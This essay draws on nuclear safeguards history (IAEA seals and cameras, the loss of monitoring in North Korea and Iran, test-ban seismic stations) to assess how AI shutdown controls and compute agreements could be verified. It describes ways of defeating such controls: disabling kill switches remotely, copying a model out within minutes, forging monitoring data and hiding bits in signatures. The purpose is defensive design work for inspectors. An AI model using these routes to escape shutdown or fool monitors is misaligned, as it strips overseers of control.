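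The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that by mid-2025 the field-verifiable seal was still gradually replacing the metal one. A new electronic seal had reached eight facilities in four states, and engineers had finished designing a wireless version. The agency also reported availability above 99.9 per cent for its electronic seals, cameras and other unattended equipment. That figure reflects equipment failures and does not measure how often the equipment would detect a skilled intruder.

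The new reader partly addresses Johnston's concern about procedure, since it removes some handwritten records and the long trip between the door and the laboratory. The evidence would be stronger if the agency also published how the new seal performed against people trying to defeat it.

### False alarms

Seals can be damaged or faulty without any tampering. A crew moving equipment may knock one, or an inspector may tie the knot wrongly. The technicians in Vienna classify such problems using a list of codes ordered by severity. A seal with a poor knot can still pass if the examination finds that the fault did not affect its function. If they find a slip knot, they report the seal as "unverified", meaning that the agency cannot rely on it to have revealed tampering.

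*Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* describes how an inspector's response to a broken seal depends on what the seal secured. If it secured a box of inspection equipment overnight, the inspector may just reset the equipment's databases before using it again. If it secured nuclear material below a certain amount, the inspector does not worry about it. Above that amount, the agency may have lost continuity of knowledge, so the inspector looks for other evidence, such as camera footage, and asks the operator what happened. One inspector described the mood as everyone "trying to come up with a credible story". If no explanation holds up and the quantity is large, inspectors return urgently to recount the unsealed material.

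A 2014 IAEA guide for states recommends settling discrepancies before the inspectors leave, by checking records, re-measuring items and re-examining seals. It also mentions that some operators keep a diagram showing every seal on the site. This takes little effort and helps reduce accidents, because contractors who know where the seals are will be less likely to damage one.

An inspector told Weichselbraun that inspections have satisfactory results "99.9 percent of the time". The IAEA carried out 3,136 field verifications in 2023, so at that rate about three would have had unsatisfactory results. The number of damaged seals could be much higher, because inspectors find an innocent explanation for many of them before closing the file.

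Frequent accidental breaks would make tampering easier to hide. An inspector who has seen trolleys damage 50 seals will probably assume that a trolley broke the next one, and someone who tampers with a cabinet can offer the same excuse. An inspection agreement therefore needs to specify a response to unexplained breaks that is mild enough for people to carry out. Retesting the control the same day is a more credible response than shutting down the data centre.

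### What an inspector could seal in a data centre

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024)) calls the IAEA's seals the most significant precedent for inspecting hardware in detail. Most of what a data centre contains would make a poor candidate, but a few items look suitable:

- The cut-off switchgear, meaning the breakers and relays that disconnect the power. The seals would have to cover the cabinets where someone could connect a bypass, as well as the switch itself, and the changeover equipment that brings in the generators.
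- The cabinet that holds the inspector's monitoring equipment. IAEA inspectors already leave instruments on site in sealed cabinets. For devices that record traffic in AI data centres, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests tamper-evident enclosures and routine inspection of a random sample.
- Management ports, the sockets through which technicians can restart or reconfigure a machine without going through its normal software. A seal on an unused port would reveal that someone had plugged in a cable. It is no help on a port that staff use every day.
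- Spare capacity, such as idle servers, powered but empty racks and unused fibre connections. If the host has declared that a row of machines is out of use, an intact barrier around the row supports the claim.

For the last of these, the IAEA has an alternative to sealing every item. Its laser curtain detects anything that crosses into a storage area, and by the end of 2024 the agency had installed it at five facilities in four states. A curtain across an aisle of idle racks could replace hundreds of seals if there were no other way in, such as through the floor or the network.

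Seals could also protect the host's secrets. IAEA inspectors sometimes leave sensitive photographs and design documents at the site under seal, so that the state keeps custody of them and inspectors can check that nobody has altered them. A data centre's wiring plans could likewise stay in the building under seal.

Sealing is easier if the builders plan for it. According to the 2014 guide, adding holes for seals to an existing container takes a long time and may affect its certification, and the agency prefers to attach seals to large fixed structures. Switchgear fits that preference better than a server on sliding rails.

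An intact seal also gives little assurance if the equipment behind it is fake. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle AI chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an alleged plan to show inspectors non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already left the country. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm that equipment works, examine labels for tampering and check the credentials of the people showing them round. For a shutdown control, the equivalent is to confirm that the switch actually carries current to the servers before sealing it.

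### Why a server hall is harder than a vault

A nuclear vault may stay shut for years, so any opening stands out, but technicians open data centre cabinets routinely. Suppose a site has 500 sealed server cabinets and each is opened four times a year. That makes 2,000 legitimate openings a year, more than five a day, and each needs a record, a new seal and somebody the inspector trusts to fit it. At $40 apiece, the IAEA's top figure, the seals and their administration would cost $80,000 a year, which a large AI company could easily afford. It would be harder to find an inspector for five openings a day and to spot one hostile opening among 2,000 ordinary ones.

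Nuclear planners have faced a similar problem. Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel will need transport casks sealed about once a day for several decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), a paper by Sandia researchers, says that sending an inspector each time would be an onerous burden on the IAEA. It proposes seals that the operator could fit, check and remove with the agency's approval, and suggests that they could also reduce inspectors' work elsewhere.

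A data centre's staff could do the same with electronic seals that log every opening. But this gives the host more opportunities to cheat, and it suits an inspector who is worried about outsiders or a rogue employee better than one who suspects management. The inspector would at least want to compare the seals' logs with repair tickets and deliveries, and attend some openings unannounced.

It would be more practical to seal only a few enclosures, such as those around the switchgear and monitoring equipment. If there were ten, each opened once a year for planned maintenance, an inspector could attend every opening. Technicians open server cabinets too often for seals to be practical, so the servers would need other checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes counting chips by their unique identifiers and jointly monitoring the entrances through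 which hardware comes and goes. Baker suggests that inspectors examine randomly chosen chips for tampering.

The nuclear remedy for a broken seal also works less well for AI shutdown controls. If inspectors recount the material in a vault and find all of it, they regain much of the assurance they lost when the seal broke. If a seal on a data centre's cut-off breaks, they can retest the switch, but somebody might have disabled it for a week and copied a model to another site during that time. Copying leaves the original file in place, so an inventory would not reveal it.

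The main limitation of seals is that they cannot show changes made through software. An engineer in another city can disable a control remotely and leave every seal in the building intact. Intact seals are therefore not evidence that a software-only kill switch still works.

Seals are therefore most useful on a control that people can alter only by hand. A seal on a relay's box protects the relay's settings if they can be changed only with a dial inside the box, but not if the relay also accepts new settings over the network. The network may still need to carry the order to stop, so the host would have to build a relay that obeys that order but ignores remote changes to its settings. The inspector would need to test this before closing the box.

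## Inspectors' cameras in Iran and North Korea

A broken seal on a relay's box shows that someone opened the box, but not who it was or what they did inside. A camera facing the box could record both. The IAEA uses seals and cameras together at nuclear sites, and its experience in North Korea and Iran shows what happens when the host country no longer wants them there.

### How the cameras work

The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, according to its own figures. A typical camera points down at a pool of spent reactor fuel and takes a still picture every few minutes. Inspectors set the interval based on how long a violation would take. If a crew needs an hour to lift a fuel cask out of the pool, a camera that takes a picture every ten minutes will photograph the crane at work about six times. Some systems take extra pictures when the scene changes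 or a sensor trips.

The camera has to keep working in a building the host controls. It sits in a tamper-indicating housing and has long-life batteries in case the power fails or someone cuts it. Inside, a secure core protects the critical electronics and the optical sensor, according to the IAEA. Each picture carries a digital signature that identifies the camera and shows that nobody has altered the picture since. Encryption stops outsiders from viewing it. The signature can't show that the scene was real, however, because someone could still hang a photograph of an undisturbed pool in front of the lens.

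If the state permits remote transmission, the camera can send its pictures straight to the agency. Otherwise they stay on a storage device until an inspector collects it. IranWire reported in 2021 that seals protected the cameras' memory compartments in Iran and that the agency examined the seals at its headquarters. Review software picks out the pictures in which something moved, and an inspector compares them with the operator's declarations. If the operator declared one fuel transfer in May and the pictures show two, the inspector asks for an explanation.

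The agency uses two methods that do not share a weakness, such as a seal and a camera, where a single failure would have serious consequences. It does this mainly for material that is hard to measure again, such as spent fuel inside a welded storage cask. If the lights fail overnight and the camera records only darkness, an intact seal is still evidence that the cask stayed closed, so nobody has to cut it open to check. Two cameras on the same power supply would not count as independent if one power cut could disable both.

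### How often inspectors need to look

The IAEA decides how often to inspect based on how much nuclear material a violator would need for a bomb and how quickly the violator could convert it. The agency's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. Conversion time is how long it would take to turn that material into finished metal bomb components. The agency used conversion times to set its timeliness goals, which specify how soon inspectors should be able to detect that a significant quantity is missing.

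| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides or other compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20 per cent uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

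The goals only roughly match the conversion times. Someone who stole plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish making bomb components about three weeks before the next one. The glossary's estimates assume, though, that the violator has already built every factory, tested every process and prepared the non-nuclear parts. They also leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb. The agency now adjusts its inspections to each state, so these figures are a starting point for planning.

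Cameras and seals make such a schedule practical, because an inspector who finds an unbroken record does not have to measure everything again. Under the verification agreement summarised in *Containment and Surveillance*, inspectors also use them to concentrate measurement at a few key points.

### North Korea in 2002 and 2009

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site and monitored the freeze with seals and cameras. They watched a small reactor, a plant for separating plutonium, and a pool holding about 8,000 spent fuel rods. By common estimates, the rods contained at least 25 kg of plutonium, or about three significant quantities.

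The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after US officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme and the promised fuel oil deliveries stopped. On 12 December, North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor and asked the agency to remove its equipment. On 21 December, North Korean technicians began cutting seals and disabling cameras, first at the reactor and then at the pool. The agency knew almost immediately because its inspectors were there. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of the month, and in January it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which it had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

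Governments had about as early a warning as possible. By North Korea's account, its engineers finished extracting plutonium from the rods by the end of June 2003, about six months after technicians cut the seals. The IAEA's board reported the country to the UN Security Council in February 2003, but the council adopted no resolution against it until 2006, the year of its first nuclear test. Inspectors were never able to verify how much plutonium the rods yielded or where it went.

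Inspectors returned in July 2007, when North Korea shut the reactor down under a deal with five other countries. On 13 April 2009 the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and the next day North Korea told the inspectors to take down their equipment and leave. They removed the seals, switched off the cameras and left within two days. North Korea carried out its second nuclear test on 25 May.

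In November 2010 officials at Yongbyon showed visiting American scientists a hall of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and said it held 2,000 of them. The hall was in a former fuel fabrication building that the agency had monitored until the expulsion, and the officials said construction had begun in April 2009. Satellites could photograph the roof throughout, but outsiders learned about the centrifuges only when North Korea chose to show them.

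### Iran from 2021 to 2022

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), gave the IAEA more access than its ordinary agreement with Iran did, including continuous monitoring of the equipment that made centrifuge parts. The United States withdrew in May 2018. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran dropped its commitments step by step from May 2019 and abandoned the last of them on 23 February 2021.

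Under a compromise, the cameras stayed in place and continued to record. The agency could not see the recordings, which Iran kept and would hand over only if the United States lifted its sanctions.

On 23 June 2021 saboteurs attacked a workshop in Karaj, near Tehran, that made centrifuge rotors and bellows. Iran blamed Israel and took down the agency's four cameras, one of which the attack had destroyed. When inspectors examined the remains in early September, the destroyed camera's storage device was missing. It might have burned, or someone might have taken it. Iran refused to let the agency install replacements, saying it first had to find out whether the attackers had exploited the cameras.

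Western governments planned a resolution against Iran for the board's September meeting. They dropped it after Iran agreed to prolong some monitoring and invited the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, to Tehran, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. Grossi visited in late November and described the negotiations as inconclusive in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. By the time Iran agreed to new cameras in mid-December, the agency had a gap of about six months in its record of the workshop and had lost the destroyed camera's pictures from before the attack.

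A much larger gap opened in June 2022. The board had criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran responded by removing 27 cameras and other JCPOA equipment, including an instrument that measured enrichment continuously. About 40 cameras remained because Iran's ordinary agreement with the agency required them. Iran removed the equipment openly, so the agency knew immediately. Grossi warned that within three or four weeks the agency would no longer be able to reconstruct the record.

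No settlement came in time, and the IAEA reports that it has lost, and cannot restore, continuity of knowledge about the production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. Inspectors can count the centrifuges that Iran shows them, but they cannot establish how many others the workshops made while unmonitored.

### Iran after the June 2025 strikes

Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants, and were at one on 11 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites two days later, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law on 2 July. The attacks caused the first break in the record, and Iran then refused to repair it.

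When the bombing began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg and estimated the rest from operating records. At 60 per cent, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* similarly reports that the material would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, and that the agency and Western powers believe most of it is intact.

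For a while the agency seemed to be regaining access. An agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025 set out how inspections would resume, and on 19 November the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. The board passed a resolution the next day demanding information about the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

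By June 2026 the IAEA had no access to any of Iran's declared facilities except the Bushehr nuclear power plant. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency acknowledges that it could provide no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. Its guidelines call for checking highly enriched uranium every month, according to Reuters' *Verifying Iran’s enriched uranium stock is ‘long overdue’, IAEA report says*. The agency's latest report, circulated on 13 November 2026, came 17 months after the first strikes.

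Inspectors have also never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to visit the next day, but that was when the bombing started. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Since 2021 Iran has not followed the rule that states must submit design information as soon as they decide to build, which helps to explain why the agency heard about the plant so late.

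The diplomatic response was slow. The board had found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025, the day before the strikes, and the agency's statute obliged it to report this to the Security Council. According to a joint Western statement published by the UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the board put off the report at five meetings in a row to give Iran more time. It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3. The Arms Control Association, in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), considers council action unlikely because Russia and China opposed the decision and both have a veto. At the November board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

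Iran's ambassador to the agency says the damage makes safe access to the bombed sites impossible. Iran also refuses to discuss inspections while the US president threatens further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It has asked the agency to protect the confidentiality of its work, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme. The damage does not explain why inspectors cannot visit undamaged sites, but the concern about confidentiality is harder to dismiss, because a precise record of where a country keeps its uranium would also help someone planning to bomb it. An AI company could raise a similar objection to giving inspectors a full map of its cut-off switches.

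### Why visible removal did not settle anything

North Korea and Iran could not remove the monitoring equipment without the IAEA knowing. This is useful because a government that wants to end monitoring has to do so in public and answer for it. Both governments acted openly, except possibly in the case of the storage device that went missing at Karaj, so these cases provide little evidence about secret tampering.

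The agency knew that the cameras had been removed, but not what happened afterward. In principle, it could recover some of the lost information by weighing and sampling the uranium, if Iran let inspectors in and presented all of the material. It cannot recover the history of centrifuge production.

The removals also did not put enough pressure on either government to reverse them. Reactors and centrifuges run equally well without cameras, so neither country lost any production by removing them. A larger budget would not have solved the problem, because the extra monitoring in Iran was cheap. The IAEA puts the cost of the JCPOA work and the associated inspection rights at €10.4 million a year.

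The cutbacks closely followed international criticism. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2009 the day after the Security Council criticised it. Iran removed the 27 cameras within days of the board's censure in 2022, and it cancelled the Cairo agreement on the same day as the 2025 resolution. An inspector whose access depends on the host's goodwill may lose that access by reporting a problem. An AI evaluator who works at a company's invitation could face the same pressure, which is a reason to base access on law or on a contract that the company cannot end early.

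### Would automatic triggers have helped?

Some treaties let one member demand a short-notice inspection, called a challenge inspection, of another member it suspects of cheating. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had this right since 1997 but have never used it. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue that countries do not make formal accusations when the suspect has a great power as its patron. They want a future AI treaty to let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. Their proposal came out of a two-day research event that Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held in April 2026.

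The proposal draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. International inspection bodies used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other, and the proposal uses this as a model for AI. A monitoring network would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud service use, plus any data companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit sites when the data looked unusual or a member asked, and would routinely visit the most important facilities.

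Events at Isfahan in February 2026 come close to a direct test of the idea. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. On 6 February the IAEA told Iran what it had seen and asked to inspect the tunnels, without any government having to make an accusation. Iran refused in a letter dated the same day.

North Korea had done much the same in 1993. The IAEA's measurements did not match the country's plutonium declaration, so the agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, although it later suspended the withdrawal. In 2002 no trigger was needed, because inspectors were present when technicians cut the seals.

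Karaj offers the best case for the proposal. Inspectors first saw the broken cameras more than two months after the attack. If the loss of signal had entitled them to visit within days, they would have had a better chance of finding the storage device, or at least learning what had happened to it. But Iran might not have followed the rule, since it refused access to the workshop for months afterwards.

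An automatic trigger therefore removes the need for an accuser, but it does not stop a country from refusing an inspection. In Iran the longest delay came after the finding of noncompliance, when the board waited 15 months to report it. A treaty that triggered inspections automatically would also need automatic penalties for refusing them, such as a halt to chip deliveries. Even then, a powerful member could block enforcement, much as Russia and China can in the Security Council. Triggers look more promising within a single country, where a regulator could fine a company that turned inspectors away or seek a court order to let them in.

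The threshold for a trigger would be hard to set. Andersson Sundén and colleagues list calibrating triggers among the work still to do. If 1,000 data centres each produced three false alarms a year, inspectors would have to make 3,000 visits a year, about as many as the IAEA makes worldwide. If the treaty organisation raised the threshold to avoid these visits, it would miss smaller violations.

### Warning time for an AI shutdown control

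Nuclear inspectors can work to a monthly schedule because turning stolen material into a weapon takes weeks or months. An engineer can disable a software control in seconds. Copying a model takes longer, but if its files total one terabyte and the data centre has a spare 10-gigabit-per-second connection, the transfer would take only a little over 13 minutes. By the IAEA's reasoning, an inspector would have to check every few minutes, which only automatic monitoring can do.

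The response would have to be just as fast. Under the process OpenAI described after the July incident, staff have up to 30 minutes to decide whether an alert is false. In this example, the copy would be complete in less than half that time. Even if a monitor reported the transfer perfectly, staff could be left able to stop only the original.

Ordinary cameras work well for slower violations, such as removing a few hundred servers, which requires trolleys, a loading bay and probably a lorry. If loading takes an hour, a camera that takes a picture every ten minutes should record it, just as it would record a cask leaving a fuel pool. A camera could also watch the room with the cut-off switchgear, where few people have reason to go, and a seal on the cabinet would provide a second, independent check. A camera in the server hall would mostly record routine work.

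For software, a log on the host's computers and an inspector-controlled device on the network cable would satisfy the principle of two independent methods better than two logs that the same administrator can edit. A cheat would have to defeat the log and the device in different ways.

Karaj also shows the risk of leaving the only copy of a record with the host. A data centre could send its monitoring records to an outside custodian as it produces them, encrypted if necessary to protect trade secrets. A fire, a cyberattack or a dishonest manager could then interrupt the record but could not erase what the custodian already held. The inspector might still not know which of the three caused the interruption.

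Iran's centrifuges kept running when monitoring stopped. A fail-closed AI system would shut down if its monitor were removed, so the host would have a commercial reason to restore it quickly. Faulty monitoring equipment could also cause expensive outages. With a second independent monitor, the system could run for a short time on one and stop only if both failed. The fail-closed design would not stop a copy that someone had already moved elsewhere.

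Monitoring equipment for AI would also need replacing more often than the IAEA's cameras. In *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System*, Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi (2016) write that engineers developed the current camera around 2007 and the agency first used it in 2010. They expected the agency to need a successor from 2025, and the successor to last at least ten years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months, so a monitor that lasted as long would face at least five generations of AI systems. Some of these might be much better than their predecessors at finding the monitor's flaws.

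## Seismic stations on foreign soil and the trustworthiness of their data

Iran and North Korea admitted inspectors and later shut them out. In the nuclear test ban talks of 1962 and 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union could not even agree on how often inspectors should visit. Seismometers, which record ground movement, could detect an underground explosion from far away, but scientists could not always distinguish it from an earthquake. American negotiators therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, worried that they would spy. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, Soviet officials saw little difference between espionage and verifying military activity without disarmament.

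### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

The number of inspections the Americans requested began as a formula. Arthur Dean, who led the US delegation, recalled in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963) that he had asked for one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists had counted no more than 60 such tremors a year, which would have meant 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, so the request could rise to 20. In November 1962 Dean told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that better instruments had brought the request down to about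 eight to ten inspections. Kuznetsov refused to link inspections to the number of tremors. The formula also rested on a political judgement, because seismology could not establish that one in five was the right ratio.

Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, had to correct Khrushchev's impression that Dean would accept between two and four inspections a year. Dean also pointed out that a small quota is worth less than it looks, because with three inspections a year, officials would always hold one back and argue over whether to use another. In April, according to the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, the US and British ambassadors offered a total of about 30 inspections over seven years. The offer did not break the deadlock, and the treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed later that year left out underground tests.

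Both governments had also discussed sealed, unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes", which scientists took up at a conference in London in September 1962. Khrushchev offered three. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the United States wanted at least seven to ten. Kennedy objected that the proposed sites lay outside the main earthquake zones, and suggested that observers visit periodically and set up portable seismometers on the stations' pedestals. He still wanted some inspections, because even good stations would leave some doubtful cases.

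### Daley's three warnings

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, uses this history to examine a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any AI training run that would use more than a certain amount of computing. Laboratories and data centres would produce tamper-evident records, and a joint body would compare them with chip inventories.

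Daley first warns that evidence of compliance often contains secrets. To confirm that a training run stayed below the limit, a monitor might ask about chip numbers, utilisation and network traffic. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and which sites do national security work.

The second warning is that better analysis lets a rival learn more from the same reports. A series of harmless-looking reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments once the rival combines them with satellite images and electricity data. The rival can also store the reports and analyse them years later with stronger AI.

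The third warning, from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is that instruments do not determine how much verification is enough. Opponents of a test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on assumptions about geology and construction, and each side could stress the assumptions that suited its case.

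Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. Fear of spying limits access, limited access leaves doubt, and domestic opponents cite that doubt to demand more access. A better monitor can therefore make agreement harder.

The test ban talks support the individual warnings better than they support this loop. Dean cited American research on detection as a reason for asking for fewer inspections, so better instruments narrowed the gap in that case but did not close it.

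The first two warnings also apply less to shutdown controls than to training runs. An inspector who tests whether a breaker cuts the power learns little about what the servers were computing, but would learn more from the logs of a monitoring control, which describe that work. The third warning applies to both shutdown controls and training runs. If a regulator and a company have not agreed how long a control may be out of action before an inspector must notice, either can change the standard later.

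To address leakage, Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the host should be able to check what the inspector's equipment collected, kept and passed on. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this would work for AI computing against a hostile state. By the 1980s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories had solved most of the much narrower problem for seismic data.

### Who can read the data and who can forge them

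Gustavus Simmons, a Sandia mathematician, had led the group that developed the first locks to prevent unauthorised use of US nuclear weapons, according to Sandia Lab News' *Gus Simmons*. The test ban posed a different problem because an inspector who leaves a seismometer in another country needs to know that its data arrive unaltered, while the host needs to read everything the instrument sends in case it is also being used to spy.

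A station can encrypt its readings with a key that only it and the inspector have. If each message includes something the inspector expects, such as an agreed ending, a forged or altered message will almost certainly lack it after decryption. But the host cannot read the messages, so it must trust the inspector that they contain only data on ground movements.

The station could instead send its readings openly and add an authentication code, a short number that it calculates from the readings and the shared key. The host can read the data but cannot produce a valid code for a false reading. The inspector, who has the key, can. An inspector who wanted to accuse the host could fabricate readings of an explosion, calculate the code and show both to the United Nations, where nobody could establish whether the record came from the station.

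Giving the host the key does not help, because then the host can forge records too. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a compromise in which the host receives each key just after the station has used it. The host can then check the last message for concealed information, but only after it has left the country.

Public-key signatures solve this by using a private key to sign messages and a public key that can only check them. The private key stays inside the sealed station, and everyone else gets the public one. The host can check each message before forwarding it, the inspector can check it on arrival, and neither can forge one. Omura describes a station that sends its signed data to both countries, and perhaps to a United Nations site, in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications*.

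The small example below uses RSA, a common signature method. The public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7.

1. The station's record number 12 is a ground movement of 58 units. The station writes this as 1258.
2. It calculates a hash, a short number derived from the message. Here the hash is the sum of the digits: 1 + 2 + 5 + 8 = 16.
3. It raises 16 to the power of 7 and divides the result by 33. The remainder, 25, is the signature.
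4. It sends 1258 and 25, with neither number encrypted.
5. The inspector adds the digits and gets 16, then raises the signature to the power of 3, which gives 15,625. Dividing this by 33 leaves a remainder of 16. The two results match, so the record passes.
6. If the host changes 58 to 28 to make an explosion look like a small tremor, the digits add up to 13, but the signature still gives 16.

Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can find the private one by trial and error. Real hashes are also much better than a sum of digits, which would not change if someone swapped 58 for 85.

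The cryptography protects the data only if the private key stays secret. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, the station had to create its keys after both sides had sealed it. Otherwise a government could disown an embarrassing record by claiming that an official had defected with the key and forged it. The designers put the seismometers in a steel tube, lowered it into a borehole and filled the hole with concrete, so the seismometers would probably detect anyone digging them up.

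Each side might also suspect the other of building hidden functions into the equipment. One proposal was for one side to build several stations and the other to dismantle some of them. If the host dismantles nine of ten stations, chosen at random, a single doctored station has a one-in-ten chance of being installed in the borehole.

In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons announced a complete solution after nearly two decades of work. The solution linked two or more authentication channels so that each party had to trust only the part it had contributed. Nothing was secret, and the parties could forge data undetected only if they all conspired.

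Sandia later recommended public-key authentication for the stations of the worldwide test ban network in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996). A companion security review, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), extended the recommendation to commands sent to the stations. Commands to an AI shutdown control also need authentication, since an intruder who can fake a "resume" order can undo a shutdown.

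### Hidden bits in a signature

In the late 1970s Simmons noticed that a signature could carry a secret message. The United States was then considering a scheme to let the Soviet Union count American missiles under SALT II, an arms limitation agreement, without learning their locations. Trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, so a surprise attack would have to hit every silo. A sensor in each silo would report "missile" or "no missile", and a Soviet cryptographic module would sign the report. More than 100 reports of "missile" would show that the United States had cheated.

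The scheme was safe only if each message contained one bit of information, the yes or no. Ten more bits would be enough to identify any of the 1,000 silos, because ten bits have 1,024 possible values. If the module could hide those bits in its signatures, Soviet planners could aim only at the 100 occupied silos.

Simmons called such a hidden route a subliminal channel. In the simplest version, the signer has two private keys, and both produce signatures that pass the same public check. The host sees a valid signature on the expected message. An accomplice who knows both keys can tell which one the signer used and read it as a 0 or a 1.

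Simmons later showed how to hide much more in a signature method by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal, which uses a fresh random number *r* for every message. The signature is a pair of numbers, *x* and *y*, that satisfy

*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1)

where *m* is the message, *u* is the private key and *p* is a prime number that everyone knows. The "mod" means that the two sides leave the same remainder when divided by *p* − 1.

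For example, take *p* = 11, *u* = 7 and a message of 5, and suppose the module is designed to report silo 3. It uses 3 in place of the random number, which gives *x* = 8 and *y* = 3. The host sees 5, 8 and 3 and can confirm that the signature is valid. An accomplice who knows the private key substitutes the numbers to get 5 = 56 + 3*r*. Because *p* − 1 is 10, only the last digit matters, so *r* = 3. With numbers of realistic size, the host could not solve for *r* without the private key.

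Creating the private key inside a sealed station should block this version, because no accomplice would know the key. A rigged module could still hide a message in the signature, at positions that whoever rigged it had agreed on with an accomplice. The module would try one random number after another until the right bits appeared there. Ten hidden bits would take about 1,000 attempts on average.

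The American experts had already approved the protocol when Simmons saw it, according to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018). The National Security Agency, which had helped develop the protocol, accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it was easy to prevent. The government never used the scheme, which Simmons attributed to its cost. The details of the story are uncertain. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) names the missile as the Minuteman, but ScienceBlogs suggests that Simmons may have confused it with the later MX.

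One remedy is a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each record, as in the RSA example with record 1258, so the signer can't hide anything extra in the signature. Sandia did not always use such a method. *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* (1992) describes a module for treaty data that followed the US Digital Signature Standard, and the textbook chapter uses that standard's algorithm to show how a signer can hide bits.

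*Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) gives the host a more active part. The station proves that a message is genuine by answering random questions from the inspector. The host mixes its own random numbers into the exchange, which scrambles any hidden message but still lets the inspector check the result. Desmedt notes that a station could also signal through slight variations in timing, which need separate countermeasures. It could also hide bits in the last digits of its readings, where they would look like noise.

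### What a signed AI log proves

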